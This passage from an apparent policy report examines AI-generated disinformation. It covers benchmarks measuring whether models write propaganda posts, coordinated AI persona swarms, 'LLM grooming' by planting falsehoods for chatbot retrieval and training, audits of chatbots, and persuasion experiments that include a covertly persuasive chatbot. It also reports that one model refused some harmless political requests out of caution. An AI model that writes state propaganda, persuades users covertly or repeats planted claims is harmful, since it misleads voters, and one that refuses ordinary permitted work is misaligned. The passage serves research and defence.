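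The other test, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), uses propaganda already in circulation. It takes claims from a system that collects about a million items a week from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. It keeps claims that would do serious harm if people wrongly believed them, and drops any that a fact-checking model rates as true. Each week it prompts models to write social media posts supporting 50 of these claims. The prompts come in four versions, from a plain instruction to a role as a news influencer, and none mentions disinformation. Another model judges whether each response preserves the claim, makes it worse or weakens it. This judge agreed with human labels on the main question in 92.3% of cases.

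A model's integrity score is the share of responses that neither preserved nor amplified the claim. In July 2026, scores for 17 models ranged from 9.3% for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. An operator who submitted 1,000 such requests to each could expect about 907 usable posts from Ministral 14B and 90 from Claude Haiku 4.5. The Ministral models often made the claims worse by inventing details. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote a post and never amplified the claim, but it preserved the claim in 44.5% of responses and weakened it in another 35.4%.

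In the NATO centre's test, plain requests succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 48% for the most effective jailbreaks, but in InfoOps Bench the plainest request got the most compliance. The results probably differ because the NATO centre's testers asked openly for forbidden material, while Quelle and colleagues asked for a post about a political claim, which looks like ordinary office work. A real operator has no reason to say that the claim is propaganda.

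Models can also refuse requests for reasons other than good judgement. When Quelle and colleagues asked for posts on uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied only 70% of the time, so part of its high score comes from general caution about politics. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of these harmless requests but only 18% of requests based on well-documented criticisms of China, so its refusals may reflect censorship as well as safety.

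Both tests measure whether models comply with requests, but neither shows whether readers would see or believe the posts. InfoOps Bench also covers only English, the language in which models' safety training tends to work best. The average score matters less to an operator than to a regulator, because the operator can test several models and use the most compliant one that writes well enough.

### Coordinated AI personas

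All the operations described so far depend on people to plan them and adjust their tactics. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026) that AI agents could take over much of this work. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to people's reactions, need minimal human oversight and can work across platforms.

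Platforms usually catch fake accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence. If 50 accounts post the same sentence within a minute, one person is probably controlling them. AI agents in a swarm could each have their own slang, interests and posting hours, so this test might miss them. They could also spend months in a community discussing football or childcare before they mentioned politics. The swarm could test many versions of a message on different groups, keep those that got the best response and repeat the process much faster than a human team.

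The central worry is false consensus. It is reasonable to give a claim more weight when several people confirm it, but only if they formed their views independently. Suppose a witness is twice as likely to report an event if it happened as if it didn't. Five independent witnesses multiply the odds that it happened by 2⁵ = 32. Five personas controlled by one operator multiply the odds by 2 at most, and leave them unchanged if the operator would have made the report either way. A reader who mistakes the personas for independent people becomes far too confident that the event happened, even if they trust each one only a little.

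Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. Much depends on whether platforms reward coordinated messages, and people may protect themselves by moving to smaller groups or relying more on established news outlets. They also admit that the best-known earlier operation, the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, had little visible effect. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no change in opinions or turnout. They take this as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But the result could equally show that propaganda mostly reaches people who already seek it out, in which case more content would not help much. To have a greater effect, a swarm would have to win followers in communities that the older accounts never reached, as Schroeder and colleagues predict.

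Most of the new evidence on AI swarms comes from simulations. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulation of 50 AI agents on an imitation of X. Ten acted as operators promoting a fictitious candidate, and 40 acted as ordinary users. The operators coordinated without human direction, and a later version with 500 agents gave consistent results. This supports the claim that agents can organise a campaign, but it doesn't show how people would respond, because the audience was also made up of language models.

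*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. Three of the researchers, including Schroeder, also co-wrote the *Science* article. They run each campaign twice, with and without the hostile operators, and measure how much further the simulated public moves towards the campaign's goal when the operators are present. The public did move, but the researchers had set the rules for how a message changes a simulated person's beliefs, and they say the result doesn't estimate persuasion in the real world. The tool is more useful for comparing campaigns and testing whether a detector would notice them.

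As the EEAS describes them, Overload and Spamouflage in 2025 still looked more like the older botnets than like swarms. They worked across platforms and varied some of their content, but they kept to recognisable routines, and Spamouflage's accounts mostly interacted with one another. Analysts found them through this repetition. The kind of swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe would avoid such repetition and be much harder to find, especially since most large platforms restrict the data that outside investigators can see.

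## Can disinformation be planted in the AI systems people consult?

An influence operator can try to mislead a chatbot's users without breaking into the chatbot, by publishing falsehoods online and hoping it picks them up. Language models learn from text on the web, and many chatbots also search the web before they answer. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, called this tactic "LLM grooming" in February 2025. Its definition, quoted in The Daily Declaration (2025), begins with "the malign intent" to make language models more likely to reproduce a certain narrative. Anyone who uses the term is therefore claiming something about an operator's purpose, even if they have only observed a chatbot repeating a falsehood.

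### A network with few readers

Most accusations of grooming concern the Pravda network. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in a February 2024 report that called it Portal Kombat. The network's websites look like news portals for particular countries or regions but copy their content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, links the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea.

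Counts of the network's size differ. DFRLab found several hundred portals, while The Daily Declaration reports at least 150 domains, in at least 46 languages and aimed at 49 countries. One domain can host several portals, which may explain the difference. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published more than 10,000 articles a day, or over 3.6 million a year. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, put the 2024 figure at about 6,000 a day, rising to as many as 23,000 in May 2025, according to Pulse-Z. Software evidently produces most of these articles. When protests broke out in France in October 2026, the network published 4,299 articles about them in 17 languages, and nine in ten were copies made within five minutes of the original, according to Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026).

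Hardly anyone seems to read the result. The Decoder cites traffic data showing fewer than 1,000 visitors a day to one of the sites. The low readership led the American Sunlight Project to suspect that the real audience was machines. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI developers, can collect a page whether or not people read it.

### Training and retrieval

Planted text can reach a chatbot's answers through retrieval or training. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web and adds text from the results to its prompt before answering. To be used, a false article only has to rank well for that question on that day. Chatbots usually list their sources, so researchers can count how often they link to a given site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that chatbots, Wikipedia articles and X's Community Notes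 had all cited Pravda sites.

Counting links to propaganda outlets misses falsehoods that arrive through reputable sources. In Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), answers to questions in Latvian contained no direct links to propaganda outlets, but they did link to Wikipedia articles that contained false statements in line with the Kremlin's messages.

Training leaves much less evidence, because a model contains no record of which pages shaped which answers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language articles from the network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A monthly crawl covers roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 had been in one crawl, they would have made up only 0.002% of it.

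The lab then gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of known propaganda articles and had it continue the text. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from the Russian network RRN, although the archive held nearly 10,000 RRN pages. Most Pravda articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023, so the lab could not test whether a model had memorized them.

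DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", and cites the finding that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. But that backdoor had a rare trigger, whereas an article about Ukraine competes with a vast amount of other reporting on the same war. A study in *Nature*, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), provides better evidence that state-controlled text can shape a model. Models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. But those governments control much of the domestic press, which is a far bigger undertaking than running a network of copied websites.

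### What the audits found

Researchers audit chatbots by asking them about known falsehoods or contested subjects and scoring the answers. In March 2025, the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network about a third of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). Seven months later, a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* put the figure at 5% (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

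Later results are just as far apart. ISD tested chatbots in five languages in 2025. The 2026 audits include one by the think tank Demos, which InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises, and NPR's experiment with NewsGuard. Others are GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, for the NATO centre in Riga, and Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*

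| Audit | Questions | Chatbots or models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread | 10 | 33.5% of answers repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it, 18.2% were inconclusive |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions in English about Kremlin claims | 4 | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited a Pravda site |
| ISD | The war in Ukraine, in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian | 4 | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources |
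| Demos, in InternetUA | Claims from a Russian foundation under EU sanctions | 5 | About one in six supported the claim; 52% rebutted it |
| NPR | 30 questions in English on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods | 6 | About three-quarters debunked the claim |
| GDI | Kremlin-aligned claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 | About 70% repeated the claim, some with a warning |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's 2026 election, in three languages | 4 | Hostile-state sources in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |
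| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions generated from Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine | 5 | Under 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives |

Some of these figures measure different things. An answer can cite RT to contradict it, and GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim but warned the reader about it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral Large did so in 48%. That is about 20% and 34% of all their answers on contested or false claims, still well above the 5% in the Harvard study.

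### Why the choice of questions matters so much

Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots 13 questions. Three were broad, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and concerned claims that journalists had widely debunked. Five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as one claiming that the Pentagon supervises 13 bioweapons laboratories in Armenia. The other five came from NewsGuard's audit. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in none of 96 answers to the broad questions, 20 of 160 answers to the obscure ones and 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's.

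The researchers attribute this pattern to data voids, topics on which little reliable text exists. A search about NATO forces in Ukraine returns plenty of journalism, but a search about the 13 laboratories may return only the sites that spread the story, because reporters saw no need to refute it. The chatbot writes its answer from whatever the search returns.

GDI deliberately asked only about data voids, such as whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and got by far the highest rate of repetition. Greene and Shapiro sampled much more widely and found a lower rate, which fell further when their questions resembled ordinary ones about Ukraine. Both results can be right, since GDI measured something close to the worst case. The wording of the question also matters. According to The Insider, the chatbots ISD tested cited Russian sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions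 and 24% of answers to manipulative ones. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often real users ask each kind of question.

The choice of questions doesn't fully explain the gap between the two 2025 studies. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard published neither its full prompts nor its coding scheme, used prompts designed to evade safety filters, and failed to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard later found that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in general 35% of the time in August 2025 (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). The similar figure for Pravda's stories may therefore reflect how chatbots handled recent false claims, whatever their source.

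The Harvard study's own weakness is its small size. Its 416 answers came from only 52 pairings of a chatbot with a question, each repeated eight times, and all the Pravda links came from five of those pairings. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but never cited a Pravda site. Its mistakes must have come from somewhere else, or from a source it didn't cite.

### The language of the question

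Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues collected 18,263 answers from AI assistants in a study of Latvia. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids don't explain the pattern. Most of these sources were openly Russian state media and institutions, and the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. The share of answers with hostile sources didn't rise before the election, so the researchers mainly blame the way AI assistants choose sources in Russian. In a comparison with Sweden's election, 20.9% of answers in Russian cited hostile sources.

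According to Riddle, ISD found that language made little difference, but the five languages it tested did not include Russian. In another audit, which its author describes for the European Leadership Network, the Chinese model DeepSeek was entirely accurate in English and Ukrainian but endorsed Kremlin terminology in 29% of its Russian answers. An ally with many Russian-speaking citizens would learn little about their exposure from an audit in English.

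The answers in the Latvian study were generally factual, though they rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. What people would use instead of chatbots also matters. In NPR's experiment, chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that search engines put above those results did so more often.

### Is it deliberate?

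Several officials and researchers treat the strategy as established. Sadeghi and Blachez write that NewsGuard "has confirmed" it, and DFRLab calls the intention almost certain. In *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot's confident answer in cognitive warfare*, Mukhina (2026) reports that the head of Ukraine's drone forces has made the same accusation. They can point to the huge output, the tiny readership and the site maps that help crawlers find every article. They can also cite John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

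All of this evidence has other possible explanations. Ordinary news sites also publish site maps to help search engines find their pages. Copying articles is so cheap that an operator might do it for very little return, and Alyukov and colleagues note that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The Atlantic Council suggests that the network's operators were probably trying to get round sanctions on Russian outlets, since a banned outlet's article can still circulate under another site's name. Dougan's remark shows that somebody pitched the idea to officials, but not that the Pravda network's operators adopted it.

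Alyukov and colleagues also argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas this one copies pro-Kremlin material regardless of what Western media cover. The five-minute copies in France fit that description. Still, a network that copies everything into dozens of languages will fill some voids even if nobody targets them. The researchers also accept that they can't rule out deliberate targeting.

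Grooming by the Pravda network is best treated as a strong suspicion. Kallas's assertion about it isn't conclusive, since the disclaimer in the EEAS report presents the findings as its authors' judgements, subject to revision. Internal plans would be stronger evidence than traffic figures. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes a plan that Russian influence operators called Project 2026, which went beyond spreading fabricated stories on social media.

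### Blocking bad sources and supplying better ones

The simplest remedy is to stop chatbots from retrieving known propaganda sites. GDI tested this on Claude with a blocklist of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the blocklist and for only one with it. But the blocklist made no detectable difference to whether the answers agreed with the false claim. The counts were 10 and 13 out of 34, and a sample this small could reveal only a large effect. Other sites may have carried the same claims.

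A blocklist also has to cover the right sites. Blocking only the Pravda network would have removed about 1% of the hostile citations in the Latvian audit. Openly state-run outlets matter more, yet most chatbots still give users content from Russian state media under EU sanctions, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). A total ban would make it harder for users to find out what Moscow claims, which they may reasonably want to know. GDI accepts citations of such outlets if the chatbot names the source and puts the claim in context.

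Developers could instead rank reliable sources higher, but better sources don't guarantee better answers. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini cited no Kremlin domains, ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions, and Claude almost always corrected them. No model did best on all three measures. DFRLab proposes auditing training-data archives such as Common Crawl and filtering out propaganda before developers use them. DFRLab reports no experiment comparing models trained with and without such a filter.

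Alyukov and colleagues would rather fill the voids by supporting journalism on neglected subjects and having search companies work with news organisations. They also suggest warning banners on searches that return little reliable material. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, reported by NPR, gives some support to filling the voids. AI tools were wrong more often when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce, and fact-checks seemed to improve models' answers greatly once they entered the training data.

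However, a fact-check takes much longer to produce than a five-minute copy. The Latvian results also suggest that more text in English or Latvian may not help someone who asks in Russian. Publishers could produce more reliable material in Russian, or developers could make chatbots search in several languages whatever the language of the question. Chatbots can already do this to some extent. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR of cases where a chatbot found the only existing rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

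## How much does AI-generated disinformation change beliefs or votes?

A false story that a chatbot repeats, or a fake video with a million views, does political harm only if it changes what people think or do. An influence operation can be measured by its output (how much it publishes), its reach (how many people see it), its effect on belief (how many of them change their minds) and its effect on behaviour (how many then vote differently or stay at home). Reports on these operations contain many figures for output and reach because those are much easier to count.

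A hypothetical example shows how a widely viewed video can change few votes. A fake video gets 1,000,000 views from 400,000 people, half of whom can vote in the country concerned. If it persuades 1% of those 200,000 voters, it changes 2,000 minds. Many of the 2,000 may still vote as they would have anyway. If one in ten switches from one leading candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 400 votes, because each of the 200 switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

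In an electorate of 5 million, 2,000 people are 0.04%. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, roughly 75 times the size of that change, so a poll that finds no effect can't rule out a small one. It would also be wrong to attribute all 2,000 to AI, because the operator might have persuaded most of them with a crudely edited video instead. The 1% is the least certain number in the example, and experiments are the best way to estimate it.

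### What happens when people pay attention

Some of the earliest evidence concerns GPT-3, an OpenAI model now many generations old. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns with probable links to Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write new articles on the same topics. They surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021. Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the article's main point, such as that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. Agreement was 47.4% among readers of the original propaganda and 43.5% among readers of GPT-3's version. When a person improved the prompts and chose the best of three outputs, agreement rose to 52.7%.

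So even a primitive model could replace a propagandist's writers with little loss. But the respondents answered right after reading an article the survey gave them, and many had probably never thought much about the topic.

Most newer experiments test conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest, in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. After an average of nine minutes, the typical version of the experiment had moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. This average could come from many small movements, so it doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

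GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, which implies an effect of about 7 points for the message. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, never added more than one point. Telling the model to fill its argument with facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

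Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by AI models and rated 81% accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system designed for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. However, the errors don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

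In a study published in *Nature* the same month, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,000 participants talk to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Voters in Canada and Poland also moved towards the candidate they had liked less, as Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to a press summary from Nature Asia. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that models have more information about some positions than others, which would spread errors unevenly even when they are told to be truthful.

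AI can now persuade people better than professionals can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers. The AI's effect on opinion was 4.6 points larger than the debaters' and 5.9 points larger than the canvassers'. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how many claims it can fit into a conversation. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied.

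The same team contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In the invented example, about 300 of the 2,000 changed minds would remain if the effect faded at the AI's rate. Anyone running an operation to change votes therefore has good reason to act shortly before polling day, leaving little time for the effect to fade or for journalists to expose the operation.

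### Changing minds and prompting action

Opinions and actions respond to different methods of persuasion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to put their names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation with an AI model that argued for the petition raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject.

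The AI versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Of eight strategies, fact-heavy arguments were among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If voting works the same way, a hostile operation might gain more by getting sympathetic voters to the polls than by converting opponents. But signing a petition takes less effort than voting, and none of these experiments measured votes in an election.

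### From a paid conversation to a social media feed

The participants had agreed to take part, were paid, and spent several minutes on the argument. Nature Asia points out that those in the *Nature* experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Someone scrolling through a feed may look at a post for only two seconds. They are probably also less on guard, which could make a brief message more effective than it would be in a survey, provided they notice it.

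The experiments estimate the effect on people who engage with an argument. The average effect on everyone who sees it also depends on what share of them engage. Suppose an article moves attentive readers by 7 points, but only one in 100 people who see it in their feeds reads it attentively. If the others are unaffected, the average shift is 0.07 points.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured this gap directly. They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.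 The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The table gives the shifts in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The two middle figures are estimates that assume the chatbot had no effect on people it never argued with. The second is less reliable because it depends on when people happened to raise suitable topics.

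| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks with the stealth chatbot, everyone in the group | 0.034 |
| The same, only people it argued with at least once | 0.068 |
| The same, people whose conversations offered an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

On a yes-or-no version of the question, the single conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, while the stealth chatbot shifted it by one point, which is within the margin of error.

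Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even the people it argued with moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. The hidden arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversations. Users also rated the stealth chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or continue using it.

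The experiment concerns a company manipulating its own chatbot. A foreign government would normally have less control, since it can only publish material and hope a chatbot repeats it. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot restrained and did not train it to persuade. But they chose an issue on which they thought opinions would be fairly easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues.

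An operator could start the conversation instead of waiting for a rare opening. In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. The operator would still have to find people willing to argue with a stranger for ten minutes.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best field evidence comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 its operators copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. On 20 September they began using AI to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News. The date is clear because an article published that day included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

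*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after its switch to AI, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during the busier part of the earlier period, and covered a wider range of subjects. The team then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main points. The older articles did so slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

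AI thus seems to have helped the operators publish much more without making each article less convincing. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time. They also didn't measure how many people read the site, so the 2.4-fold increase in output doesn't show that its influence grew by the same amount.

The site's biggest success probably owed little to the extra articles. The site helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues think the stream of rewritten news mainly made the site look real, so that a few carefully invented stories would seem credible. Well-connected people who repeated the yacht story gave it an audience the site could not have reached alone.

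### What elections can show

Researchers can document the online manipulation around an election, but its effect on the outcome is mostly guesswork, because nobody can rerun the vote without the manipulation and compare the results. This is true of Romania's 2024 election, Moldova's in 2025 and Hungary's in 2026.

Romania is the case that governments mention most. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom few had expected to do well, came first in the opening round of the presidential election after a surge of support on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, citing undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI in the campaign. The court ruled on whether the contest had been fair and did not estimate how many votes the manipulation had changed. Romanian intelligence files described coordinated accounts and paid influencers, neither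 of which requires generative AI. Many voters were also angry with the established parties, which could explain much of Georgescu's support. The annulment is therefore good evidence that the state took the interference seriously, but not that AI changed how people voted.

In Moldova, where the interference mixed suspected AI content with older methods, the pro-EU governing party kept its majority. The party might have won by more without the interference, so its win doesn't prove that the interference failed.

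Researchers who monitored the Dutch election of October 2025 found relatively little AI content, but some deepfake posts drew 23 times as much engagement as standard political content, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). The Observatory calls the AI content "highly effective", which overstates the evidence, because people also comment on posts to mock them and the few posts that spread furthest are a poor guide to the typical one. The Observatory also describes the election as fundamentally fair.

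Spain voted on 29 November 2026. A quarter of the disinformation that a Spanish fact-checking alliance debunked around the election consisted of unfounded claims of electoral fraud, according to EU DisinfoLab's newsletter *Disinfo Update* (2026). AI-generated videos and fake polls targeted candidates on all sides. In a separate check of nearly 1,200 TikTok videos about the election, one in five spread fraud claims. An earlier issue of the newsletter also mentions Russian interference aimed at the election. These figures describe the content, and nobody has yet published an estimate of its effect on the vote. Politicians and voters can also make fraud claims without using AI.

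Most false content in Europe doesn't seem to require AI. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) covers 1,525 articles that 35 fact-checking organisations published in September 2026. AI had created or altered the content in 235 cases, or 15%, and the fact-checkers found no sign that the people responsible for the rest had needed it. Fact-checkers choose what to investigate and may miss well-made fakes, so these figures don't measure everything that circulates.

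### Would more or better fakes matter?

Sceptics take the figures above as a sign that propagandists never needed AI to produce enough effective material. An old photograph with a false caption costs nothing and works well enough. People who want stories that confirm their views can already find more than they have time to read, so demand limits misinformation, and extra supply mostly competes for the same readers. Simon adds in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that political views are hard to shift and that people discount messages from sources they distrust. He thinks AI is unlikely to swing election results in the near future.

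Experience from before generative AI supports his view. At its height, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people who published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week during the 2016 US election. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites an estimate that this material reached 126 million Facebook users, but notes that researchers still dispute whether it had any concrete impact.

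Small effects may add up. Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe a statement they have seen before, a tendency called the illusory truth effect. Campaigns have long exploited it by posting the same message from many accounts, though identical wording makes them easy to spot. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines how AI could repeat a message in different words. The idea is plausible, but in the one long field experiment, Velez and colleagues surveyed their users every week and found no clear sign that the stealth chatbot's effect grew. Users who saw its arguments more than twice as often as others were no more persuaded. Most of them saw only one or two, however, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from dozens.

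Another reply is that very few votes can decide an election, and Velez and colleagues agree that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close one. Suppose 5 million people vote and the winner leads by 20,000. The result would be reversed if just over 10,000 people, or 0.2% of voters, switched from the winner to the runner-up. In the invented example, each video switched 200 votes, so an operator would need more than 50 equally successful videos that all persuaded different people. That is a lot of videos, but a well-funded state might manage it. It would be harder to know in advance which election will be that close, and the other side would be campaigning for votes at the same time.

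Better models might also be more persuasive. In the *Science* experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 points to its effect on opinion. Training a model specifically to persuade could add more. It raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model of the time. Operators with modest budgets can therefore afford persuasive AI. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, expects AI to reshape political persuasion through volume, because a model can produce endless plausible and authoritative-sounding information.

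None of this gets people to read the material. Swarms of AI personas might, but some of the researchers who first warned about them wrote in October 2026 that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, expect people and AI to work together first, with people supplying local knowledge and access to platforms. On current evidence, large numbers of AI-generated articles and videos are likely to persuade few people, but a persuasive AI that people talk to willingly and often could have a much larger effect.

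### The liar's dividend

AI fakes can also do harm when nobody believes them. Once the public knows that AI can forge a convincing recording, a politician caught on a real one can claim that it is fake. The lawyers Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend.

Another invented example shows why the excuse can work even on sensible people. Suppose voters think there is a 20% chance that a minister takes bribes, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then hear a recording of the minister accepting one. Such a recording would emerge in 20% of cases where a minister is guilty, and a forgery would appear in 1% of cases where the minister is innocent. The recording then multiplies the odds of guilt by 20, to 5 to 1, or about 83%. If cheap voice cloning raises the rate of forgeries to 10%, even a genuine recording only doubles the odds, to 1 to 2, or about 33%.

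The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with American adults, using reports of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely dismissed a report as misinformation kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologised. The excuse worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video. The video result is reassuring, but it could soon be out of date if people trust video less as they see more fakes.

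The same doubt can spread from recordings to elections. Simon worries less that AI will change votes than that people will stop believing elections are free and fair because they think politicians use AI to interfere, even if this hardly ever happens. Spain's fraud stories show that such suspicions already have an audience. Governments could add to them by blaming AI for results they dislike when they have no evidence that it changed any votes.

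## Who is responsible for countering foreign disinformation, and where do allies disagree?

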